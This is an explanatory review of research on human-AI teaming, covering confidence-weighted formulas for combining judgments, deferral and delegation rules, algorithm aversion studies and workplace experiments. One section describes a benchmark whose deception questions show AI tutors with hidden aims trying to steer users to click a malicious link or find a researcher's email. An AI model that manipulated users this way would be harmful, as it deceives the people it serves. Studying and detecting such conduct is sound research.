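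Kerrigan and colleagues could estimate the quantities they needed from as few as ten images with known answers. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) states the strong assumption this requires, that the person's answer is independent of the machine's prediction. If both tend to mistake the same dogs for cats, the formula, like a person, can double-count their shared evidence.

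### A formula that takes seconds

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replaced the Bayesian model with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a yes or a no. For a choice between two options, each party contributes a number, *x*. Its size is the party's confidence, and its sign is positive for the first option and negative for the second. The probability that the first option is right is

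1 / (1 + *e*^−(β₀ + β_H*x*_H + β_M*x*_M))

where the β weights come from past cases and reflect how accurate each party is and how well its confidence tracks its accuracy. If the weights are 1 for the person and 2 for the machine, a person with confidence 0.9 in the first option narrowly outweighs a machine with confidence 0.4 in the second, since 0.9 − 0.8 is positive. At a confidence of 0.7, the person would lose. A further teammate needs only one more term.

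Yáñez and colleagues tested this on BrainBench, a test of telling the real summary of a neuroscience study from a version with altered results. They used 503 judgements by 171 neuroscientists on 100 pairs of summaries, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 language model. The version whose wording a model scored as more predictable counted as its choice, and the difference in predictability served as its confidence.

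The models were more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert improved every team of one, two or three models. The experts were right 82% of the time when their confidence was high and 63% when it was low. When the researchers removed confidence from the formula, adding an expert no longer reliably helped. On Steyvers and colleagues' noisy images, however, mixed teams did equally well without confidence. The regression was more accurate than the Bayesian model. It also took seconds to run on the BrainBench data, whereas the Bayesian model would have taken 12 to 13 days.

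The experiment's design favoured complementarity. Yáñez and colleagues avoided the strongest models available and used test cases on which the experts were not too far behind, because a much better teammate may leave the other with nothing to add. The result shows that a weaker human judge can improve a stronger model's answers, but the experiment used Llama 2, which dates from 2023, and neuroscientists may not be able to do the same with the models of late 2026.

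The no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to these formulas because they are fitted to a joint record of predictions and outcomes, but they depend on new cases resembling the old ones.

### Doctors and language models as one group

Combining answers is harder when there is no fixed list of options. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for their five most probable diagnoses in each of 2,133 written patient cases. The cases came from an online medical training platform, where doctors had submitted 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses for them.

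Software first matched different wordings of the same disease to a standard medical vocabulary. A diagnosis at rank *r* on a list then scored 1/*r*, multiplied by a weight for the doctor or model that produced the list. Each model had its own weight, based on its accuracy in a separate set of cases. The doctors shared a single weight because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases.

If a doctor and two models, all weighted equally, each rank a different diagnosis first but the same one second, the shared diagnosis wins with 1.5 points against 1 for each of the others. Agreement is evidence that a diagnosis is right because the medical vocabulary contains more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong diagnoses tend to differ from one another. On a yes-or-no question, two parties who are both wrong must give the same answer.

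The five models together did better than 85% of the doctors. Adding one doctor still improved the accuracy of each model, though the best model gained least. The best model left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases, and a single doctor had listed it in about 30% of those (a tenth of all cases). A single doctor missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the best model listed it in about half of those. Groups of five doctors missed it in 22% of cases.

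Two models were also more likely to make the same mistake than a doctor and a model were, which is why adding a doctor could help even when the doctor was less accurate than a second model. Zöller and colleagues warn that the gains are probably larger than a clinic would see. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over routine or very difficult ones, and nobody tested whether a treating doctor would make good use of the group's list.

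In a trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, seventy clinicians made the final decision after working with a version of GPT that compared its diagnosis with theirs and commented on where they agreed and disagreed. They averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave it second, against 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the assisted clinicians could be due to chance. The trial offers no evidence that the clinicians added to the AI's accuracy, though it isn't a direct test of formulas against doctors because it used different cases and scoring.

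### Who should get the case?

All these formulas need an answer from the person on every case. Deferral can save the person's time, because an AI can settle some cases alone and pass on the rest. The expected loss of a deferral rule is the average, over all cases, of

(1 − *r*) × *L*_AI + *r* × (*L*_person + *c*)

where *r* is 1 if the rule gives the case to the person and 0 if the AI keeps it, *L* is the cost of any error that party makes, and *c* is the cost of the person's time. To make the total as small as possible, the rule should give the person a case only when the person's expected loss plus *c* is lower than the AI's expected loss. If all errors are equally costly and the person's time is free, the case should go to the person exactly when they are more likely than the AI to be right.

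For example, suppose the AI has a 60% chance of being right about a scan and the radiologist has a 65% chance. If only accuracy matters, the radiologist should get the scan. But if the time spent reading it counts as a tenth of the loss from an error, the radiologist's expected loss is 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45 and the AI's is 0.40, so the AI should keep it.

To learn a rule that assigns each case to a person or an AI, designers need past cases that record the information available before anyone decided, the AI's answer, the person's answer and the correct one. They also need to decide how much weight to give each kind of error and the person's time. The person must have answered some cases that the AI would normally keep, since otherwise designers can't tell whether the person would have done better on them. Once the rule is in use, designers stop getting these answers, because the person sees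 only the cases it passes on.

Many rules use the shortcut of sending a case to a person whenever the AI's confidence is low. This works if people do reasonably well on the cases that are difficult for the AI.

### People delegating to AI, and AI to people

In the working paper *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, which they later extended, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) compared an AI that could delegate to people with people who could delegate to an AI. Online workers sorted 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten categories for each. One group could hand any photograph to an image classifier without seeing its answer. They knew the classifier's overall accuracy and earned the same for a correct answer whether they or the classifier gave it.

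When the classifier could delegate to a person, its answer for a photograph counted if its estimated chance of being right was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. Otherwise, the person's answer counted.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People, who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI, which could delegate to people | 87.0% |
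| Perfect choice between the two answers | 89.9% |

The AI's simple rule added 10 points to its own score, out of the 12.9 that perfect choice would have added. Of the 146 pairs, only 3 did worse than the AI alone. People who could delegate did not clearly outperform people who couldn't, and they did worse than the AI.

These workers sorted all 100 photographs, and Fügener and colleagues worked out afterwards whose answer the rule would have used for each one. In a real workplace, people would receive only the photographs that were difficult for the AI, and they might sort those with more care or with less.

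To find out why people delegated badly, the researchers ran a second experiment in which workers rated their certainty from 1 to 4. One group could choose when to delegate. The researchers advised a second group to delegate whenever their certainty was below 4, and in a third group the computer delegated those cases automatically. The share of photographs that went to the AI was 13% in the first group and 34% in each of the others. Accuracy was 74.8% in the first group and only slightly higher in the second (76.7%) and third (77.5%), neither of which clearly differed from the AI's 77%.

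People readily followed the advice to delegate more, so reluctance to use the AI can't explain these results. *Enhancing AI Use*, a later study of delegation, distinguishes delegating too few tasks from delegating the wrong ones, and the advice seems to have fixed only the first problem. Fügener and colleagues blame poor metaknowledge, meaning that people are bad at judging what they know. Average certainty rose with accuracy on photographs that at least 70% of people got right, but had almost no relation to accuracy on harder ones.

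People did have some sense of their limits, however. When they judged a photograph themselves instead of delegating it, they were right 87% of the time when they were most certain and 43% when they were least certain. They knew their limits least well on difficult photographs, where good delegation mattered most.

In a later experiment, showing workers their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after each photograph barely changed either delegation or accuracy. But the AI's rule still worked when the researchers blurred the photographs and the AI's accuracy fell to 54%. People alone scored 48%, yet having the AI pass them the photographs it was less than 50% sure of would have raised accuracy to about 63%.

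### The same rule with a language model

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried deferral on a much wider range of work. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, factual research, long texts, logic puzzles and deception by AI systems. The AI answer to each question was the most common of 20 responses from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and the human answer was the most common among several online workers.

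The researchers left out one source on which the AI was almost always right, used part of the remaining data to set the rules, and tested the rules on 952 questions. The AI scored 68.9% and people scored 49.9%. People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of questions, so always assigning each question to whichever would get it right would have scored about 77.8%.

The best rules reached 69.3% accuracy, which is about 4 more correct answers than the AI alone. Perfect assignment would have added about 85. The study was far too small to detect such a gain reliably, so the true effect could be zero. The rules left between 93% and 99% of the questions with the AI.

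The simplest rule passed a question to a person when the AI's confidence was below a threshold. Other rules also used people's confidence, but this saved no time because people had to answer first. None of the rules identified many of the questions on which people did better than the AI.

One reason is that, on the questions about deception, the AI's confidence was useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Participants read conversations between a user and an AI assistant, or records of an AI agent at work, and judged whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Xu and colleagues measured how often GPT-5-mini was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 50%, and all 39 ways of measuring its confidence scored close to that. Recalibration can lower the AI's stated confidence from 90% to 75% to match its accuracy, but it can't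 separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same confidence.

The best measure of the AI's confidence scored about 80% over the full mix of tasks, so it was often a useful sign of when the AI was wrong. But people usually found the same questions hard. On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident, it scored 37.7% and people scored 35.2%. Passing all of these questions to people would have lowered accuracy slightly, though giving each one to whoever would answer it correctly would have raised accuracy to 53.3%. Deciding when to defer requires knowing whether the person is more likely to be right than the AI, which the AI's confidence alone doesn't show.

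This also suggests why Fügener and colleagues' rule did so much better. Their workers were almost as accurate as the AI overall and must have done well on many of the photographs it was unsure of, whereas Xu and colleagues' participants were 19 points behind. Xu and colleagues' participants were also not specialists. Some questions required graduate-level science, and experts might have corrected more of the AI's errors. The participants could also look things up with other AI tools, so their answers may share some errors with GPT-5-mini's.

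The type of question might be a better guide than confidence. In one set of conversations with an AI tutor that had a hidden aim, people were better at noticing when it tried to talk the user into finding a researcher's email address, and GPT-5-mini was better at noticing suspicious links. In factual research, all 12 questions that only people got right needed a single search, while the AI did better on questions that required linking several facts. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, describes a similar idea, conditional delegation, which marks out in advance the kinds of case where the AI is trustworthy. But Xu and colleagues noticed their patterns only after seeing the results and haven't tested a rule based on them.

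### Helping people with the hard questions

If people aren't good enough at the questions that the AI passes on, designers can try to help them. Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of help on the 122 low-confidence questions. In one, participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the other, the AI split the question into smaller tasks, answered those it was confident about, passed the rest to the participant and then assembled a final answer. The table shows the average accuracy of individual participants, or of the assembled answers:

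| | All 122 questions | AI right (46) | AI wrong (76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| AI's top two answers | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Smaller tasks | 26.3% | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Showing participants the top two answers raised their score to the AI's level of 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from questions the AI got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain was small enough to be due to chance, and participants adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was right. Adding this help to the assignment rules didn't raise the best overall score above 69.3%.

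Suggestions were most useful when they made an answer easier to check, for instance by pointing to the relevant part of a long story. On tedious questions, such as those that required working through a long logical expression, a wrong suggestion could tempt people to skip the work.

One test of whether a language model can delegate to people had GPT-5-mini split questions into smaller tasks. It produced about nine tasks per question and gave people the fifth of them for which its confidence was below 80%. This helped with factual questions made up of separate searches. On 20 of these, the most common assembled answer was right 55% of the time, against 45% for unaided people and 30% for the AI alone. On 12 graduate-level science questions, the most common assembled answer was right only once, while unaided people got half of them right.

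The method failed on all 17 questions about deception. In one conversation, an AI tutor discussed gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the question into ten tasks about weeds, ground-cover plants and keeping cats away, with none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. People often recognise this kind of manipulation, but these tasks gave the participants little chance to do so.

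## Which tasks people entrust to AI

GPT-5-mini was poor at working out which parts of a question to pass to people. People face the opposite problem when they decide what to hand to an AI, and they often rely on their beliefs about what machines are good at, before seeing the AI do the task. Early experiments on these beliefs seemed to conflict, with some finding algorithm aversion and others algorithm appreciation.

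### Losing confidence after a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments in which people bet on either a statistical model or a person. In the first, 361 participants played the part of business school admissions officers. They read the applications of past students and predicted each student's percentile rank among classmates. A model made predictions from the same information.

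Participants chose whether their own predictions or the model's for ten students would determine their bonus. Before choosing, one group made practice predictions for 15 other students and learned the right answer after each. A second group saw only the model's predictions and the right answers, a third saw both their own results and the model's, and a fourth saw no results.

The model did better than people in all five experiments. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's on the student task, and almost twice as large when ranking US states by airline passengers. Yet in all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Of the people who saw both sets of results, 83% had seen the model beat the person. In three of the four experiments, even these people were clearly less willing to bet on the model than people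 who hadn't seen it perform.

High expectations may be part of the reason. In the largest experiment, with 1,036 participants, those who had seen no results expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves 17. The true figures were 6 for the model and 2 for the participants, so the model's results were bound to disappoint. People who had seen only the model's results expected it to get 15 right, and people who had seen only their own expected to get 8.

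Both estimates fell by about half, but people lost more confidence in the model than in themselves. Confidence in the model was 3.75 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 3.34 among those who had seen only the model's. People's confidence in themselves fell from 2.92 to 2.78, a difference that could be due to chance. Even among participants who expected the model to be exactly right more often than themselves, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't. Across the five experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the person bet on the person.

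Participants also rated the model better than themselves at weighing information consistently, and worse at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. A fixed model can't learn from feedback, but the participants hardly learned from it either. In the second experiment, all 206 participants first practised on 15 students. Their average error was 29.1 percentile points during practice and 28.6 afterwards, while the model's stayed at about 22.6.

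### The same advice under two labels

People tend to discount advice from other people as well as from algorithms, so someone who rejects a model's advice may be attached to their own opinion rather than distrustful of algorithms. To separate these explanations, Logg, Minson and Moore (*Algorithm appreciation*, 2019) gave everyone the same advice and varied only whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an algorithm.

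In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds and could then revise their guess. The correct weight was 164. The researchers told some participants that the estimate came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply averaged those guesses. Logg and colleagues then calculated

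weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. The average was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. Someone who first guessed 150 pounds would move to about 156 in the first case and 154 in the second. Other experiments gave similar results:

| Task | "Algorithm" | "Other people" |
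|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict a song's place in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how much a stranger would like a possible date | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess a person's weight, with one other participant as the human adviser | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, they expected human advice to receive 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice, but it received about 0.12 less.

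People's preference for the algorithm weakened when they chose between its estimate and their own. National security professionals who make forecasts in their work relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Expertise can therefore make people rely less on algorithms without making them better at judging when to rely on them.

These findings conflict less with Dietvorst and colleagues' than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in the earlier experiments, people who had seen no results chose the model more often than the person. The aversion appeared after people saw the model make mistakes, whereas participants in the labelling experiments received advice without a record of mistakes. But the human advisers in the labelling experiments were ordinary strangers, so the results provide little evidence about whether people would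 prefer an algorithm to a doctor.

### Objective tasks and unique patients

People's trust in an algorithm also depends on how they see the task. In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann trace this to a belief that machines can be logical but lack emotion and intuition. People therefore expect algorithms to do worse on tasks they themselves approach by feeling. Their 2019 research consisted of four online experiments with more than 1,400 participants and two field studies with more than 56,000. They found that people used algorithms more for subjective tasks when the algorithms seemed more emotionally human.

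People's view of the task can change too. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* describes two Facebook advertisements that Castelo and colleagues ran for dating advice from an algorithm. Both mentioned the algorithm, but the second also claimed that objective, quantifiable data was the best basis for choosing whom to date. The second got more clicks. The service was the same, so how objective it seemed depended partly on the wording. Clicks don't show whether anyone followed the advice, though, and the claim could raise people's trust without making the algorithm more accurate.

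Participants in Logg and colleagues' research gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, even when predicting romantic attraction. This may be because they were predicting a stranger's taste and could be wrong about it, whereas someone seeking dating advice has to decide what they want for themselves.

Medical care seems to be an exception, because patients resist automation even though diagnosis has right answers. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less likely to use care from an AI than from a person and would pay less for it. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", people's worry that an AI will overlook what is special about their case.

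In three of their ten experiments, participants chose between two providers on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the second provider. The first was always human and the second was either human or a computer. The researchers varied how much better the second provider's record was. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, drew attention to the average ratings when a computer had the better record:

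| Service | Computer somewhat better | Computer much better |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for skin cancer | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Judging whether symptoms are an emergency | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Implanting a pacemaker | 5.25 | 5.48 |

All six averages are above 4, even allowing for chance, so people preferred the computer when they knew it was better. They preferred a better human by a wider margin, and this gap is the resistance that Longoni and colleagues had found. But accuracy affected preferences two to three times as much as whether the second provider was human.

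Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge had written in 2019 that people resisted medical AI even when it was explicitly better. In their 2020 reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, they explain that they meant people resist it when everything else is equal, and weigh that resistance alongside other considerations. On this reading, the two sides hardly disagree. A provider loses some appeal by being a computer, but a better record can make up for it.

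University of Michigan Health's *The algorithm will see you now?* reports a more recent experiment that fits this view. US adults chose between mock medical visits. They were up to 32.5% more likely to choose a visit when its AI performed at least as well as medical specialists. They were also more likely to choose a visit that involved a clinician.

### Capability and personal treatment

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, predict that people will prefer an AI to a person only if they think the AI is more capable and the task doesn't need personal treatment. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example that meets both conditions, and therapy and job interviews as examples where people want someone who recognises their circumstances.

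Qin and colleagues tested the idea in a meta-analysis of 442 effects from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants and 93 kinds of decision. They measured preferences with Cohen's *d*, where positive values mean that people preferred AI. The average was 0.27 (95% CI 0.17 to 0.37) when both conditions held and −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37) otherwise.

The paper's supplement gives a breakdown after the removal of eight outliers:

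| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than people | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI doesn't seem more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

When a task seemed to need personal treatment, people preferred a person whether or not AI seemed more capable. MIT Sloan's press release on the study, *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), uses skin cancer as an example and says that patients often prefer a human doctor even when an AI is more accurate. But in Longoni and colleagues' skin cancer experiment, people clearly preferred the computer when it had a much better record.

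The difference may come from how each study established capability. Longoni and colleagues gave participants both providers' records. In the meta-analysis, according to MIT Sloan, coders rated how capable AI seems at each kind of task. A patient may believe that AI is generally good at reading scans but doubt that it is better than their own doctor. Accuracy figures for both would address that doubt.

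The two conditions explain much of the disagreement among the early experiments. Guessing a weight from a photograph needs no personal treatment, and people have reason to think an algorithm does it better than a stranger. Medical care, by contrast, seems personal. The conditions only partly explain Dietvorst and colleagues' results. Watching a model make mistakes lowers its perceived capability, but their participants became less willing to bet on it even when they still expected it to be exactly right more often than they would be.

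The meta-analysis includes the 2015 and 2019 papers by all four teams, so it isn't an independent test of how well the framework explains those experiments. It also didn't experimentally vary how personal tasks looked, so other differences between tasks could produce the same pattern. Results varied a lot. With the outliers removed, a new study of a task that meets both conditions would have an 80% chance of finding an effect between −0.14 and 0.67, so some studies would find a slight preference for people.

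People preferred AI more strongly when it was a physical robot, and in countries with low unemployment. The preference was also stronger in studies that measured attitudes rather than behaviour, so people may rely on AI less than their stated attitudes suggest. Aversion was stronger in countries with more education and internet use, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people avoid AI because it is unfamiliar.

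The newest papers in the meta-analysis date from 2022, so most participants formed their views before chatbots became widespread. In a second meta-analysis, of 440 effects and 76,142 people, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a small average aversion to AI (*d* = −0.21). They describe this resistance as changing rapidly and often resulting from how researchers study it.

Two recent studies also found no general preference for people over algorithms. *In Praise of Computation* reports that participants split about evenly between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others didn't change their minds.

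Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes two reasons people avoid algorithms. They may believe the algorithm is less able, or they may dislike choosing it whatever its ability. Evidence of accuracy should change the belief but may not change the dislike. In Antoniou's experiment, participants judged answers to objective and subjective economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers.

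### An AI that fills a gap

In all these experiments, people compare an AI with a person. But someone looking for a partner may care more about whether the AI can do what they can't. Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Research note on AI as a partner* describes a series of unfinished experiments on this question with more than 700 managers in the United States and Britain. The managers first said whether their main strength was interpersonal, technical or business skill. The researchers then randomly assigned each manager an AI agent that specialised in one of those areas.

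Managers whose agent specialised in something other than their main strength reported more help with gaps in their skills than managers whose agent matched that strength, and they found the agent no less familiar. At first they rated this kind of agent as less useful, though they valued its help with their weaknesses. Overall, they rated it as more useful only if its recommendations seemed relevant to their work.

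The researchers write that these managers also performed better, but they report only ratings of support, usefulness or familiarity. The study's design would also produce much the same finding about support anyway. A manager who is weak on technical matters will naturally say that a technical agent fills a gap more than another interpersonal one would, even if its advice is poor. Managers also assessed their own strengths, so they may have misjudged where some of the gaps were.

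The experiments therefore measured perceived complementarity. To show that a gap-filling agent produces actual complementarity, the researchers would need to score the decisions managers make with the agent, those they make without it, and those the agent makes alone. Buçinca and colleagues' results on liking and trust showed that ratings can't replace those scores.

In *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) measured both teamwork and the quality of the work. They paired 1,258 people with AI agents prompted to show different levels of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as conscientiousness and agreeableness. The pairs made 7,266 display advertisements for a think tank. Almost 2,000 other people rated the advertisements, and a field test on the social network X generated nearly 5 million impressions.

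Ju and Aral found that the person's personality and the AI's each affected both teamwork and the quality of the advertisements. This suggests that the choice of AI partner can change the work itself as well as how people feel about it. But an AI's personality is separate from skills such as reading a balance sheet, so the experiment can't show whether the managers in the Poznań study were right to value an agent that filled a gap in their skills.

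### Emotion for people and analysis for AI?

A common view is that people supply emotion and context while AI supplies analysis. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Michelle Vaccaro says that people excel at subtasks involving context and emotional intelligence, and AI at subtasks that are repetitive, high-volume or based on data. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues offers little direct evidence for this, because few of its experiments divided a task between people and AI in advance.

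The view makes a prediction about reliance if people believe it and act on it. They should prefer AI for analytic tasks that involve little emotion, and people for emotional tasks that involve little analysis. Qin and colleagues tested something close to this in their supplement. Thirteen coders rated how much logical reasoning and how much emotion each of the 93 kinds of decision involves. The table shows the average preference for AI, with 95% confidence intervals:

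| | Little emotion | Much emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Much analysis | −0.17 (−0.35 to 0.02) | −0.40 (−0.56 to −0.24) |
| Little analysis | −0.51 (−0.83 to −0.20) | 0.03 (−0.34 to 0.40) |

People did not prefer AI for analytic, unemotional tasks, and they showed no clear preference for a person on emotional tasks that involved little analysis. The top row partly fits the common view, because people were more averse to AI when an analytic task also involved emotion. The bottom row shows the opposite pattern, but this is much less certain because it rests on 19 samples, compared with 131 in the top row.

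Perceived capability predicted people's preferences better than the amount of emotion in a task, which made little difference. When AI seemed more capable than people, the average preference was 0.07 for tasks with little emotion and 0.18 for tasks with much emotion, neither clearly different from zero. When AI didn't seem more capable, the figures were −0.53 and −0.50.

This doesn't refute Castelo and colleagues, because a decision can involve strong emotions without requiring the decision-maker to have any. A cancer diagnosis is frightening, for example, but reading the scan may be a purely technical job. In the meta-analysis, people seem to care about whether the decision-maker will treat them as an individual. Similarly, Dietvorst and colleagues' participants rated people as better than the model at treating each student individually, but not at treating each US state individually.

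Beliefs about what people and AI do well also need checking against measured performance. In the experiments described earlier, the AI was better at spotting fake hotel reviews, and people were better at identifying birds in photographs. Someone following the common view would probably have assigned both tasks the other way round, because spotting fake reviews seems to require a feel for how people write, and identifying birds seems to be pattern matching on data. The AI systems in those experiments are several years old, so beliefs based on these results would now need testing again.

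### A right belief and a wrong case

Even an accurate belief about a type of task can mislead in a single case. Suppose a shop manager has to predict whether each of 100 products will sell out this week. Ninety are established products and ten are new:

| | Established products (90) | New products (10) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 81 | 4 | 85 |
| Manager right | 62 | 8 | 70 |

The manager correctly believes that the AI is better at predicting sales overall. If the manager always follows the AI's predictions, 85 will be right. But for new products, the AI is right only four times in ten, while the manager is right eight times in ten. If the manager made the predictions for new products and left the rest to the AI, the total would rise to 89.

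The belief that people understand context better can lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose the manager raises the AI's forecast because a street festival will bring in extra customers. If the AI's data already included the festival, the manager has counted it twice. The manager may well know the neighbourhood better than the AI, but that knowledge helps here only if it includes something missing from the AI's data.

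Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw a model make errors in individual cases and became less willing to use it, even though it was better on average. A few errors are a good reason to stop using a model only if they show that it does worse than the alternative or reveal a kind of case that the person can recognise and handle better.

Even professionals can find it difficult to recognise such cases in advance. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, studied 758 knowledge workers in collaboration with Boston Consulting Group. AI improved their performance on some consulting tasks and worsened it on others of the same kind that seemed about as hard. A consultant would therefore have had to judge task by task whether AI would help.

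## How people and AI share analytic work in practice

At work, people choose what to hand to an AI. Their work is rarely a fixed set of questions with known answers, and the result may be a proposal, a program or a proof. Researchers have studied this division of work in product development, consulting, programming and science, and in customer service, where much of the work is emotional. Some studies are experiments that compare ways of working, while others only record who did what.

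### A product workshop at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024, each spent a day in an online workshop, working on a real problem from their own part of the business, such as an idea for a new product or its packaging.

The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone, alone with AI, in a pair, or in a pair with AI. Every pair had one person from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side. The AI tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and people who had it first got an hour's training. Experts then rated each proposal's quality from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or how. The table gives quality and feelings as differences from people working alone without AI, in standard deviations:

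| Who did the work | Proposals | Quality | Positive feelings | Negative feelings | Rated in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | 115 | +0.24 | +0.27 | +0.14 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | +0.46 | −0.23 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | +0.64 | −0.24 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. AI raised the scores of people working alone by 0.37, or about 9.6%. It raised pairs' scores by only about 0.15, a gain that could be due to chance. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues infer that roughly 40% of the gain for people working alone came from help that a pair could use too, and that the rest replaced what a colleague would have provided. They call this split indicative, and it depends on the uncertain figure for pairs.

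Pairs with AI produced the most top-rated proposals, clearly more than people working alone without AI but not clearly more than pairs without AI.

The time savings appear in the team's 2025 working paper, but the journal version doesn't list time among its outcomes. Compared with one person working without AI, one person with AI finished 16.4% faster, pairs with AI finished 12.7% faster, and pairs without AI took about as long. If one person without AI needs 100 minutes, a pair without AI uses about 200 minutes of working time, and one person with AI uses about 84. On these figures, one person with AI matched the quality of a pair without AI using about 42% of the labour.

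The experiment didn't test GPT-4 writing proposals alone, so it shows augmentation but can't show complementarity, which would require people working with GPT-4 to outperform both people alone and GPT-4 alone. The comparison with GPT-4 alone matters because the AI wrote more than three-quarters of the sentences in many of the proposals. Other participants kept none of its sentences and used it to brainstorm or test their ideas.

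AI also made proposals longer. One person working with AI wrote about 890 words, compared with 380 for one person without it. Among people without AI, length had no relation to quality, which suggests that the experts weren't just rewarding longer text. The AI users' first short ideas were also better, before anyone had developed them into full proposals.

### Narrower differences between specialists

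The experts also rated how technical each proposal was. Without AI, R&D staff working alone tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial staff tended to propose market-oriented ones. With AI, this difference disappeared, and more technical proposals scored neither better nor worse than others.

Pairs showed a similar pattern. Without AI, their proposals clustered at the technical and commercial ends of the scale, probably because one partner's view prevailed. With AI, the proposals formed a single cluster that mixed technical and commercial ideas more evenly.

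AI also made up for inexperience. Among people who seldom worked on new products, pairs without AI did barely better than individuals (+0.02). Individuals in this group who used AI gained 0.32, about the same as pairs with at least one experienced product developer (+0.31). The AI seems to have supplied knowledge that these people would otherwise have needed from a colleague.

Participants rated their positive feelings (enthusiasm, energy and excitement) and negative feelings (anxiety, frustration and distress) before and after the task. Positive feelings rose more with AI, and negative feelings fell. For pairs, however, the fall in negative feelings was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for seniority, experience, gender and earlier use of AI.

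These reactions are to a single day, and most participants didn't know each other. They had also joined a company programme to learn about generative AI, so some of their excitement may have come from getting to use it. The good feelings didn't make AI users overconfident. They were 9.2 percentage points less likely than people working alone without AI to expect their proposal to reach the top tenth.

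### Is an AI as good a creative partner as a person?

A Penn State study seems to suggest the opposite. In *Q&A*, McAuliffe (2026) interviewed two of its researchers, Roger Beaty and Clin Lai, who had compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people working with an AI chatbot. The researchers assigned partners at random. In one task, partners took turns thinking of original uses for an everyday object, such as a brick or a fork. In another, they wrote a story together.

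People working with AI listed about 12 uses per object, and human pairs listed about 10. The AI's ideas were about 13 words long, compared with three for people's ideas. The ideas produced with AI seemed more original, but not after the researchers accounted for length.

The main result was that human pairs produced more varied ideas than pairs of a person and an AI, and the gap grew as they went on. Researchers usually measure variety by having software represent each idea as a list of numbers, so that ideas with similar meanings lie close together, and then calculating the distances. Even when the researchers left out the partner's ideas, people produced more varied ideas with a human partner than with the AI. Lai suggests, as one interpretation, that people may have been less engaged when they worked with the AI.

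At Procter & Gamble, experts judged the quality of individual proposals, whereas the Penn State researchers measured the variety across a whole set of ideas. Suppose ten employees each submit a proposal. Without AI, the proposals score 6 on average and describe ten different products. With AI, they score 7 on average, but eight of them describe much the same product, so the company has only three products to choose from.

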